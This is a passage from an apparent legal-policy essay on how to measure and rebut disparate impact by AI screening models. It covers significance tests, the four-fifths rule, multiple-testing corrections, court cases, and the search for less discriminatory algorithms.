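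The agency has a stronger argument about the categories themselves. They allow a comparison between Asian and white employees, for example, but not between Korean and Indian employees, so they could hide a gap within a category. The categories have also changed. Some government forms from the 1970s counted people with origins in Southeast Asia as white, and later instructions moved them to "Asian or Pacific Islander". Such a change can create or remove a disparity without any employer treating anyone differently. The agency has also changed how employees are labelled. In the 1960s it told employers to judge by appearance, and since 2005 it has preferred employees to identify themselves.

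Losing the reports would make it harder to find problems before someone complains. The EEOC has used them to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). A group of former federal officials also objects that employers would lose industry data that can warn them early of discrimination, according to *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (Bricker Graydon, 2026). The figures leave out applicants, but an employer can use them to see whether it has far fewer women in skilled jobs than similar companies do.

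The EEOC says it would still ask for relevant records when it investigates a particular complaint, and employers would still have to keep general records of their employment decisions. But the proposal would remove requirements to keep some of those records by race and sex. For instance, organisations that run apprenticeship programmes would no longer have to record applicants' race and sex. An investigator who asked for the files could then find that they don't show anyone's race or sex.

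The law firm Littler says the timing of any final rule is uncertain. According to the CHRO Association, a group for human-resources executives, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City require similar reports from large employers, so some employers will have to keep reporting whatever happens.

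## Statistical tests and disparity thresholds

After choosing the pool and the outcome, an auditor has to decide how to judge the gap between the two selection rates. US courts and agencies have mostly used a significance test to rule out chance and the four-fifths rule to judge the gap's size, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same screen. No federal statute specifies how large a gap an AI system must produce before anyone has to explain it.

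### Which test fits which data

In Hidalgo County, the records showed whom the commissioners had picked, and the census showed who lived there. Data of this kind call for a one-sample test. If *n* is the number of people selected, *p* the group's share of the pool and *x* the number of its members selected, the gap in standard deviations is:

*z* = (*x* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

For 339 Mexican-American names out of 870, with *p* = 0.791, the formula gives about −29. This matches the 29 standard deviations in footnote 17, and the minus sign means there were fewer Mexican-American names than expected. The formula treats *p* as a known benchmark and the pool as so large that removing a name doesn't change it, which was close enough to true for 870 names from a county of 181,535 people.

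A screening model produces different data. The deployer knows who passed and who failed in each group, neither group's rate is a fixed benchmark, and the screen may pass a large part of the pool. A two-sample test compares the rates directly. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *r* the selection rate of both groups combined:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*r*(1 − *r*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

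In the earlier comparison, 15 of 50 applicants in group A passed and 9 of 50 in group B. Here *r* is 0.24, the denominator is 0.085, and the gap of 0.12 is 1.4 standard deviations. If 1,500 of 5,000 and 900 of 5,000 pass, the same gap is 14 standard deviations, so a hundred times as many applicants make the result ten times as extreme. For the smaller sample, the jury formula would give 1.2 standard deviations, because it ignores that each pass removes someone from a pool of just 100 people.

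Both formulas approximate counts with a bell curve, which becomes inaccurate when the counts are small. A common warning sign is fewer than five expected passes or failures in either group. Suppose a screen passes six of ten people from group A and one of ten from group B. If both groups had the same chance of passing, the expected number of passes in each would be 3.5. The two-sample formula gives a difference of 2.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.9%.

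Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on a bell curve. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven people out of 20, and in 2,220 of them group B gets one pass or none. Including the equally lopsided results in group B's favour brings the probability to 5.7%. An auditor with a 5% cut-off would therefore flag the screen using the bell-curve test but clear it using Fisher's, which is the right test for numbers this small.

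### What a p-value means

Each of these probabilities is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if only chance separated the groups. If gaps in either direction count, two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 4.6% and three to about 0.27%. Blackmun's "two or three" therefore covers a seventeenfold range of p-values. The choice between them made no difference in Castaneda, where the gap was 29 standard deviations, but it matters a lot in closer cases.

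The chance that a statistically significant gap is due to luck depends on how common unfair screens are, which the p-value doesn't measure. A p-value of 5% therefore doesn't mean a 95% chance that something other than luck caused the gap, though people often read it that way. Suppose 900 of 1,000 screens treat the groups alike and 100 do not. If a test with a 5% cut-off flags 80 of the 100 unfair screens, it also flags about 45 of the 900 fair ones, so 45 of the 125 flagged screens, or 36%, are false alarms.

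Like the 1 in 10^140 in Castaneda, a p-value is calculated only to test random selection, so it is not the probability of innocence. Beale blurs this point by describing a very small p-value as "the chance of this composition occurring without purposeful discrimination".

Chance is also an odd concept to apply to most screening models, because they give the same applicant the same score every time. One answer is to treat this year's applicants as a sample of the people the model will score in future. Another is to imagine shuffling the group labels among the applicants and ask how often a shuffle would produce such a large gap. Either way, a small p-value shows that the scores are associated with group membership, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

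A large p-value is weaker still as evidence of equality, since it may only mean that few people applied.

### Moultrie v. Martin

In *Joseph Clemmie Moultrie, Appellant, v. Joseph R. Martin, Warden, et al., Appellees*, Widener (1982) required standard-deviation analysis for statistical comparisons in racial discrimination cases in the Fourth Circuit, which covers five states from Maryland to South Carolina. The judge reasoned that a litigant who uses mathematics cannot choose which of its principles to apply.

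A grand jury of three Black and 15 white members indicted Joseph Moultrie for the murder of a deputy sheriff in Colleton County, South Carolina, and a trial jury convicted him of voluntary manslaughter. His claim of discrimination rested entirely on statistics. Black residents made up 47% of the county's population, but Widener used their 38% share of registered voters because the commissioners drew grand jurors from the voting rolls.

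From 1971 to 1977, Black jurors filled 32 of the 126 seats. The expected number was about 48, so the gap was 2.9 standard deviations. With the 47% figure, it would have been 4.9. Moultrie wanted the court to focus on 1977, the year of his indictment, when the gap was 1.8. Without 1971, when only one of the 18 jurors was Black, the gap for the remaining years was 2.0.

The seven-year figure therefore fell between the two and three standard deviations Blackmun had mentioned. A statistician using the usual 5% cut-off would have called it significant, since the p-value is below 0.4%. Widener called the evidence borderline and looked for further support, such as proof that the commissioners had excused Black voters more often than white ones. Moultrie could have compiled those figures but had not, so the court found no prima facie case. He lost for failing to fill gaps in the record, as Texas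 had in Castaneda.

Widener also required courts to adjust for small samples, and suggested Student's *t* distribution, which sets a higher threshold when there are fewer observations. For 18 jurors, he raised the range from "two or three" standard deviations to 2.1–3.6. He was right to want an adjustment, but the *t* distribution is the wrong one because it allows for uncertainty about how much measurements vary, and in a random draw the variation follows from the 38%. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 4.7% of randomly drawn grand juries of 18 would have three or fewer Black members. Including results at least as unlikely in the other direction brings the p-value to about 9%, so the court was right that 1977 alone proved little.

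The table in Widener's ruling also contains an error. It lists the gap for 1971 as 3.4 standard deviations, but the formula that produces his other figures gives about 2.8. The error favoured Moultrie and did not affect the outcome.

### The four-fifths rule and its status

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The rule came from California, where a technical committee advising the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission settled on 80% in the early 1970s, reportedly as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which use the term "adverse impact" for disparate impact.

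The Guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing, through a recognised method, that it relates to the job. An employer may therefore have to produce a validation study if its ratio is 0.79, but usually not if it is 0.81.

The agencies intended the 0.80 threshold to have exceptions. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. In 1979 the agencies gave the example of an employer that hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but they thought four hires too few to support a finding. That was reasonable, because someone who picked four of the 30 applicants at random would choose one woman or none 59% of the time.

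The rule was close to losing its federal basis in late 2026. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned a final rescission of the Guidelines for November, to take effect in January 2027, and a separate proposal to end their record-keeping requirements. Law360 reported that the White House review began in October. There were no reports of a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines still appear to be in force.

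The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal hiring and succeeded the Civil Service Commission, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers. OPM cited the June opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, which attacks the Guidelines' validation rules but doesn't discuss the four-fifths ratio.

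Rescission would remove the EEOC's rule of thumb but would not change liability under Title VII. The National Law Review adds that the EEOC does not expect its withdrawal to affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and that courts may continue to treat the validation principles as persuasive. Expert witnesses could still calculate impact ratios. New York City still requires the ratio in its bias audits but sets no minimum.

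### A large screen and a small one

Two invented screens show why neither measure is enough.

| | Large screen | Small screen |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 100,000 | 40 |
| Selection rates | 20.0% and 19.3% | 50% and 35% |
| Impact ratio | 0.965 | 0.70 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.008% | 17% |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points | 0.35 to 1.05 | −6 to 36 |
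| Extra passes needed to match the higher rate | 700 | 6 |

The large screen easily passes the four-fifths rule but clearly fails the significance test. Its gap is only 0.7 percentage points, though luck is a very poor explanation for it. With samples this large, a trivial difference in how two groups write their CVs could produce a significant result. The small screen's gap is more than twenty times as wide, yet it passes the significance test and fails only the four-fifths rule.

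A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true gap, calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. For the large screen, every gap in the range is small. For the small screen, the range runs from a modest advantage for the lower-scoring group to a disadvantage of 36 points, so the data are compatible with a large disadvantage or none at all.

The significance test alone would miss many serious disparities at small employers. If the true selection rates were 50% and 35%, a test with 40 applicants per group would miss the difference about 73% of the time. Using only the ratio would produce many false alarms. If a screen gave every applicant a 50% chance, the ratio would fall below 0.80 about 31% of the time with 40 applicants per group.

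A common proposal is therefore to require both, so that a disparity counts only if chance is an unlikely cause and the ratio is below 0.80. Neither screen in the table would then need an explanation. That seems right for the large one, unless 700 lost opportunities are enough to matter in themselves. Beale describes jury cases in which courts did count people, by measuring how many seats a group lost on a typical panel. Judges usually dismissed a loss of one or two. She considered the method poorly suited to proving intent, since a small group might lose only one seat even if it were completely excluded.

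A finding that the small screen needs no explanation should be provisional. If the rates stayed the same for a year and each group reached 160 applicants, the gap would be 2.7 standard deviations and the ratio would still be 0.70.

### Practical significance in the courts

Courts disagree about whether a claimant must show that a gap is large as well as statistically significant. In Waisome v. Port Authority (1991), 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 white candidates passed a written exam for promotion to police sergeant. The gap in pass rates was 2.68 standard deviations, and the impact ratio was 0.87. The Second Circuit did not find the disparity substantial enough, partly because it would have lost its statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed.

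The First Circuit refused to add such a requirement in Jones v. City of Boston (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs and could fire those who tested positive for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones, a gap of about seven standard deviations. But roughly 98.7% of Black officers and cadets and 99.7% of white ones passed, so the impact ratio was 0.99.

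The city argued that the gap was too small to have practical significance. The First Circuit thought practical significance was too hard to define, and noted that a small gap rarely reaches statistical significance without a large sample, which claimants often lack. It held that the officers had proved a prima facie case, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether the test was job related and whether the city had refused an alternative.

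The result looks right on the facts, since Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. But the four-fifths rule compares pass rates, and their ratio was 0.99. When nearly everyone passes a screen, such as a fraud or identity check, that ratio can stay close to 1 even if one group fails many times as often as another.

The court's comment about large samples is less convincing now that a vendor's model may score millions of applications, because tiny gaps will routinely reach statistical significance. Under the reasoning in Jones, a claimant in the First Circuit could make a prima facie case from the large screen's 0.7-point gap. That burden may be tolerable if the company then only has to explain the gap, but if it must prove business necessity, some test of the gap's size seems needed to keep trivial disparities out of court.

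### Testing many positions at once

A developer with 100 clients may have 100 models to test. If all 100 are fair and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about five will look unfair by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

The same thing happens within a single position when an auditor compares several groups. Beale mentions a 1983 article by Sugrue and Fairley explaining that the calculations change when more than one minority group is involved. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, and that rate may be high partly by chance. If four groups are the same size and the screen is fair, at least one pair will differ by 1.96 standard deviations or more about 20% of the time.

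One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags that position and every position with a smaller p-value.

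Suppose ten positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028 and 0.041, plus four above 0.05. The limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.005 for each one after it. The fourth value, 0.019, is below its limit of 0.020, and every later value is above its limit, so the auditor flags the first four positions. The auditor would flag six without correction, and two if the 5% threshold were divided by ten. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flags will be false alarms.

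Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied this correction to an unusually large set of real hiring decisions. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose models screen applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection, because employers were unlikely to consider lower-scoring applicants further.

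In the combined data, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the two-sample test showed a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations.

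| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants, many of which were probably due to chance. The adverse impact on Black applicants remains statistically significant for 82 positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended.

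The disparities also arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. An earlier study that pymetrics funded inspected seven models and found that the company did constrain them in training to avoid adverse impact. Evidently, a model can avoid adverse impact on the developer's training data and still produce it among real applicants.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected positions may be higher. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so the results can show a disparity but not whether an employer could justify it. Game-based tests also may not resemble CV screening.

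Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate. A regulator that uses flags only to decide where to look can tolerate some false alarms, but if a flag creates a presumption of discrimination, each false alarm forces an innocent company to defend itself.

### When selections are not independent

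All these tests assume that each selection is independent of the others. Statisticians have criticised the binomial model for this assumption since soon after Castaneda, and Sugrue and Fairley's "A Case of Unexamined Assumptions" is one such criticism. Commissioners who pick people they know may pick several from the same church, and an employer may hire a worker's friends. Selections are then clustered, so large gaps arise by chance more often than the formula predicts.

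As an extreme case, suppose the Hidalgo commissioners had always chosen names in blocks of four from the same ethnic group. The standard deviation would double, and the gap would fall from 29 standard deviations to about 14.5. That would still be overwhelming, but the same adjustment would reduce a gap of 2.9 standard deviations to 1.45.

In Moultrie, six of each year's 12 new grand jurors stayed on for a second year, so 36 people appear twice in the seven-year total. Their second year adds no evidence about how the county drew names. Allowing for the double counting reduces the gap from 2.9 to about 2.3 standard deviations. Widener knew that the holdovers made his figures inaccurate, but he could not tell from the record which jurors they were.

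For AI screens, the equivalent is one person applying for several jobs. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person rejected once was likely to fail elsewhere. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and however many positions people applied to, the rate of total rejection was higher than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rate of total rejection matched what independent decisions would produce.

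An auditor who pools data across positions should therefore count people rather than applications, or use a test that groups each person's applications together. Treating all 4.2 million applications as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. The problem is smaller within one position, where most people apply once.

### Fixed, sliding and two-part thresholds

Before Castaneda, courts mostly looked at the gap in percentage points. Beale surveyed the cases and found that challenges based on a gap of 10 points or less generally failed, those based on 10 to 15 points sometimes succeeded, those based on 15 to 20 usually did, and those based on more than 20 almost always did. The 10-point threshold comes from a remark in Swain v. Alabama. Beale criticised applying it rigidly, because the gap for a group that makes up 8% of a county can never reach 10 points.

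With a fixed threshold, everyone knows in advance what they have to meet, but this also makes the threshold easy to work around. Since a lower cut-off raises the impact ratio, the deployer of the earlier screen could pass 90% of group A and about 81% of group B, for a ratio of 0.90, and reject more applicants at a later interview. An employer could also divide the process into three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each, so that every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule but the overall ratio is 0.61. The Guidelines limit this tactic by applying the rule to the total selection process.

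A system can also pass an audit because of how the audit defines "selected". Some pymetrics clients divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. An audit that counts everyone who is at least recommended could miss a large gap in who reaches the top tier, even if the employer calls only applicants in that tier.

A threshold in standard deviations gives defendants a reason to split their data into smaller samples. With 200 applicants per group, pass rates of 30% and 18% differ by 2.8 standard deviations. If the same applicants are split evenly among four job titles, the gap within each title is only 1.4. An auditor can undo this by adding up the expected and actual numbers across the four titles, as in the calculation for several employers. Claimants may be tempted to merge data until a small gap becomes significant, or to choose the dates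 that suit them. In Moultrie, the gap was either 2.9 or 2.0 standard deviations, depending on whether 1971 was included.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction also has a loophole, because each position's limit depends on how many others are in the batch. If a developer added 90 positions with p-values above 0.05 to the ten in the example, none of the four flagged positions would remain so.

A sliding threshold requires a larger or smaller disparity depending on the circumstances. Beale found courts that accepted a smaller disparity when officials had wide discretion, and she argued that a challenger should have to show a larger one when officials drew names at random from a fairly compiled list. In Blackwell v. Thomas (1973), the Fourth Circuit thought gaps of 6, 9 and 12 points in three years might be enough, because South Carolina's system gave commissioners so many opportunities to discriminate.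 A sliding threshold makes sense when a disparity is evidence of intent, because the opportunity to discriminate is also evidence of intent.

It is less obvious where an AI screen would fall on this scale. The model applies the same rule to everyone, but people use discretion in choosing its labels, inputs and cut-off. A court that extended these cases to AI could reasonably require a smaller disparity when the developer made those choices freely than when a statute fixed the criterion. No court is bound to do so, and a developer could not know in advance how much disparity was too much. That uncertainty makes sliding thresholds harder to engineer around, but the party that describes the system more persuasively has an advantage, and developers can easily call a system "objective" whether or not it is.

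Requiring both a low ratio and statistical significance reduces false alarms, but it also gives companies two ways to avoid explaining a disparity. A small company may never have enough applicants to reach significance, and a large one only has to keep its ratio above the threshold. Suppose a screen passes 20% of one group and 16.2% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each. The company would not have to explain the gap because the ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, even though the gap is 22 standard deviations and 3,800 fewer people in the second group pass.

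A regulator could close this gap by adding an alternative trigger based on the number of people affected, and could combine each small deployer's results across years. It would also need to set the position, the period and what counts as "selected" before anyone saw the results.

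## What a developer must show and disclose to rebut

Once a disparity crosses whatever threshold a rule sets, somebody has to answer it. In Castaneda, the State lost because the commissioners never explained how they had chosen names. A model cannot testify, but its developer can rerun it on old applications, change one input at a time and train other versions for comparison. With that kind of evidence, a developer could give four different answers:

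1. The measurement is wrong, and the gap is smaller than it looks or doesn't exist.
2. A legitimate factor, such as experience, explains the gap.
3. The gap is justified because the model predicts something that matters, such as job performance or loan repayment.
4. No workable alternative has a smaller gap.

The legal rule determines which answer is enough. A neutral factor would probably be enough against a presumption of intent like the one in Castaneda, but a disparate-impact claim under Title VII also depends on whether the factor is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. No federal law now requires an AI developer to document all four answers.

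### Checking the measurement

To dispute the figures, a developer needs one row of data for each application, showing the applicant, date, position, score, decision, the applicant's group and the source of that group label. The developer can then look for duplicates, applicants assigned to the wrong group and decisions the model didn't make.

Suppose a claimant reports that a screen passed 300 of 1,000 applications from group A and 180 of 1,000 from group B. The developer finds that 20 people from group B sent ten applications each and failed every time, while everyone else applied once. If the developer counts people instead of applications, group B has 820 applicants and a pass rate of 22%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The correction is valid, but most of the gap remains.

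Outsiders often have to measure a system without this data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning, charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December the two organisations and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights group, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor first reviewed what data Upstart held and then chose the tests, so neither side could pick a test that favoured it.

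Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) takes no position on the original study, which used a different method and had less access. The monitor found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its standard of practical significance. It also found a gap in approvals for Black applicants that did meet that standard.

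### Explaining the gap with a legitimate factor

If the gap is real, the developer can try to show that it comes from a factor it may lawfully consider. The usual method is regression, as in the Baldus study, with a control for each factor that might explain the gap. In its simplest form:

pass = *a* + *b* × (group B) + *c* × (experienced)

Each term in brackets equals 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* is the gap between members of the two groups who have the same experience.

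| Experience | Group A: passed / applied | Group B: passed / applied | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 267 / 667 | 107 / 267 | 40% in both groups |
| Less than two years | 33 / 333 | 73 / 733 | 10% in both groups |
| Everyone | 300 / 1,000 | 180 / 1,000 | 30% and 18% |

Adding the experience term moves *b* from −12 percentage points to about zero, so the difference in experience accounts for the whole gap. If *b* had moved only to −5, the developer would still have to explain a gap of five points.

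But a control can itself reflect discrimination. With "the recruiter rated the interview highly" in place of "two years or more" in the table, and the same numbers, the regression would give the same result, even if the recruiters had marked group B down because of prejudice. The regression would show that the rating accounts for the gap, but not why group B had lower ratings.

Controlling for all the model's inputs proves nothing, for the same reason that comparing applicants within each postcode proved nothing. If the protected trait isn't an input, a flexible enough regression will always reduce *b* to zero. The developer should add the controls one at a time, report how much of the gap each one removes, and justify each control with evidence from outside the model.

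### The Apple Card investigation

New York investigators used this method on a large scale when they examined the Apple Card. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

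According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department used regression to check for disparate impact in data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. It also read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and had the bank explain each complainant's result. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

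The department didn't publish the regression's results, its list of controls or the overall approval rates for women and men. Readers therefore can't tell how large the gap was before controls were applied, or whether there was one.

The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful variables such as income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination. Payday lenders, for example, don't usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. A borrower who depends on such lenders can damage her credit record by missing a payment but usually can't improve it by paying on time. If the regression controlled for credit history, it would have counted the resulting difference as legitimately explained. That may be legally correct, but it leaves open whether lenders should rely on credit history.

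### Showing that the model predicts something that matters

Validation addresses that question by comparing people's scores with how they later performed. An employer might collect the scores of 500 people it hired and their sales a year later, then calculate the correlation between the two. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the scores don't track sales.

A correlation between scores and job performance for everyone combined isn't enough, because it can appear even when scores don't predict performance within either group. Suppose that 80 of 100 employees in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have high scores. In group A, 80% of employees do well whatever their score, and in group B 40% do. For the two groups combined, 72% of high scorers do well, compared with 48% of low scorers, only because most high scorers are in group A.

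| | Group A: did well | Group B: did well | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Low score | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48 of 100 |

Among all 200 employees, those with higher scores perform better, with a correlation of about 0.24, but within each group the correlation is zero. The score predicts performance only because it reflects group membership, so it gives the employer no reason to prefer one member of group B over another. An employer that relied on a validation study reporting only the combined correlation would be using the score as a proxy for group membership.

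The developer should therefore report validity for each group. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) goes further and argues that a difference in how well a model predicts creditworthiness across groups is itself a disparity that the law should address. It also argues that the traditional focus on equal approval rates and prices has missed some serious harms and held back useful innovation.

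Validation also depends on how success is measured. If a model learned from supervisors' biased ratings, a study that uses the same ratings will count the bias as accuracy. More objective measures such as sales or repayment help, but they have problems too. The New York report notes that similar borrowers default more often on subprime loans, which are riskier and cost more, than on prime loans. It also cites a 2012 settlement over allegations that Wells Fargo had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering prime loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Repayment records from those loans would make the steered borrowers look riskier than they were.

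Nobody also sees how the people the model rejected would have performed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants and 270 repay, the share of all 1,000 who would have repaid could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. The lender can narrow the range by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though it may lose money on some of them.

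### Why equally accurate models can have different disparities

A valid model may still produce a larger gap than necessary. Two models can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable. One model passes 20 unsuitable people from group A and rejects 20 suitable people from group B, so it selects 70 from A and 30 from B. Another passes 10 unsuitable people and rejects 10 suitable people in each group, so it selects 50 from each. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but their impact ratios are 0.43 and 1.00.

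Models can be about equally accurate but select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. This happens partly because training involves chance, for example in which records the developer uses and the order in which the program processes them. Repeating the same procedure with a different random seed, the number that fixes those chance choices, can change who is selected while leaving accuracy about the same.

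Developers may object that some trade-off is unavoidable when the groups differ in their share of suitable people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when this is true. It scores a model by the share of suitable people it passes minus the share of unsuitable people it passes, with the second share weighted by how serious that mistake is. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 50 suitable in group 1 and 20 in group 2. The best selection with no disparity passes 50 people from each group, made up of all 70 suitable people and 30 unsuitable ones from group 2. With equal weights, it scores 100% − 30/130, or about 0.77. A screen that passes 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable people in both groups scores only 0.60. A fairer selection with the same score is therefore mathematically possible, and the trade-off is unavoidable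 only for a screen that scores above 0.77.

This undermines the claim that any reduction in disparity must reduce accuracy. It doesn't mean that anyone could build such a model, because the calculation requires already knowing who is suitable.

### How to search, and when to stop

A developer can start by setting a minimum accuracy, retraining the model many times and keeping the version that meets the minimum with the smallest gap between groups. It can also replace inputs, choose a better label or move the cut-off. Black et al. (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, prefer this kind of broad search to training a model to balance accuracy against disparity. The search needs demographic data only to test finished models, and they think this should not count as disparate treatment. But even choosing among finished models may be suspect under the Office of Legal Counsel's view of race-conscious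 choices.

The main objection to a duty to search for a less discriminatory model is that the search might never end. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, but that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find one very close to it.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when a developer can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. After training each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on how much one more would reduce the gap between groups on average. The simplest limit is the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best so far, multiplied by the best model's entire gap, since no improvement can be larger. If the best model has a gap of 8 percentage points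 and the chance of beating it is at most 1%, another attempt will reduce the gap by at most 0.08 points on average. The developer stops when this limit is too small to justify the cost of training another model.

Hays and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets with three common kinds of model. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst versions, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The experiment trained about four million models for an estimated $165 in rented computing. The models were small and trained on samples drawn from just 3,000 records, and they expect commercial models built on much more data to vary less and cost more to retrain. Their certificate also covers only the training procedure that the developer chose to repeat,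 so a developer could retrain a model on the same biased label 10,000 times and truthfully certify that further retraining would be pointless.

### How close an alternative must come

Even when a search finds an alternative, the parties may disagree about whether it is good enough. The monitor of Upstart's lending model, Relman Colfax, found what it considered a probably viable alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants. Because any measurement of accuracy has a margin of error, the monitor recommended accepting an alternative that was likely to perform within the original model's margin. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one, saying it would compromise accuracy too much. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the company offered its own alternative,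 which it said could substantially reduce the approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim.

Suppose a model is right in 84.0% of 10,000 test cases, and the alternative in 83.7%. The margin of error for the first figure is about 0.7 points, so the alternative's score is well within it. But both models were tested on the same cases, which allows a stricter comparison using only the cases where exactly one model is right. If there are 400 such cases, the original model is right in 215 and the alternative in 185, a difference chance could easily produce. If there are only 100, the split is 65 to 35, and the original model is probably slightly better. Counting these cases would be fairer to developers than checking whether the alternative's score falls within the margin of error.

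Still, a model isn't always necessary just because it performs slightly better than a less discriminatory alternative. The monitor warned that developers may rarely adopt an alternative if it must perform exactly as well, though it accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Black et al. read the existing cases as allowing alternatives that are slightly less effective or cost somewhat more, but they find the cases inconsistent.

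A claimant's proposed alternative needs scrutiny too, because someone who already knows the outcomes can always devise a rule that beats the developer's model on past data. The rule could simply pick the people who turned out well, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how each model would probably perform on new people. They would judge whether the developer did something wrong using only the data it had before release, since it could not have known what later applicants would look like. Later data is also useful for deciding what the developer should do next. A court could also allow no further changes to the proposed alternative and run it on people who apply afterwards. That would soon show its effect on selection rates, although its accuracy would take longer to measure.

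### Who should have to search

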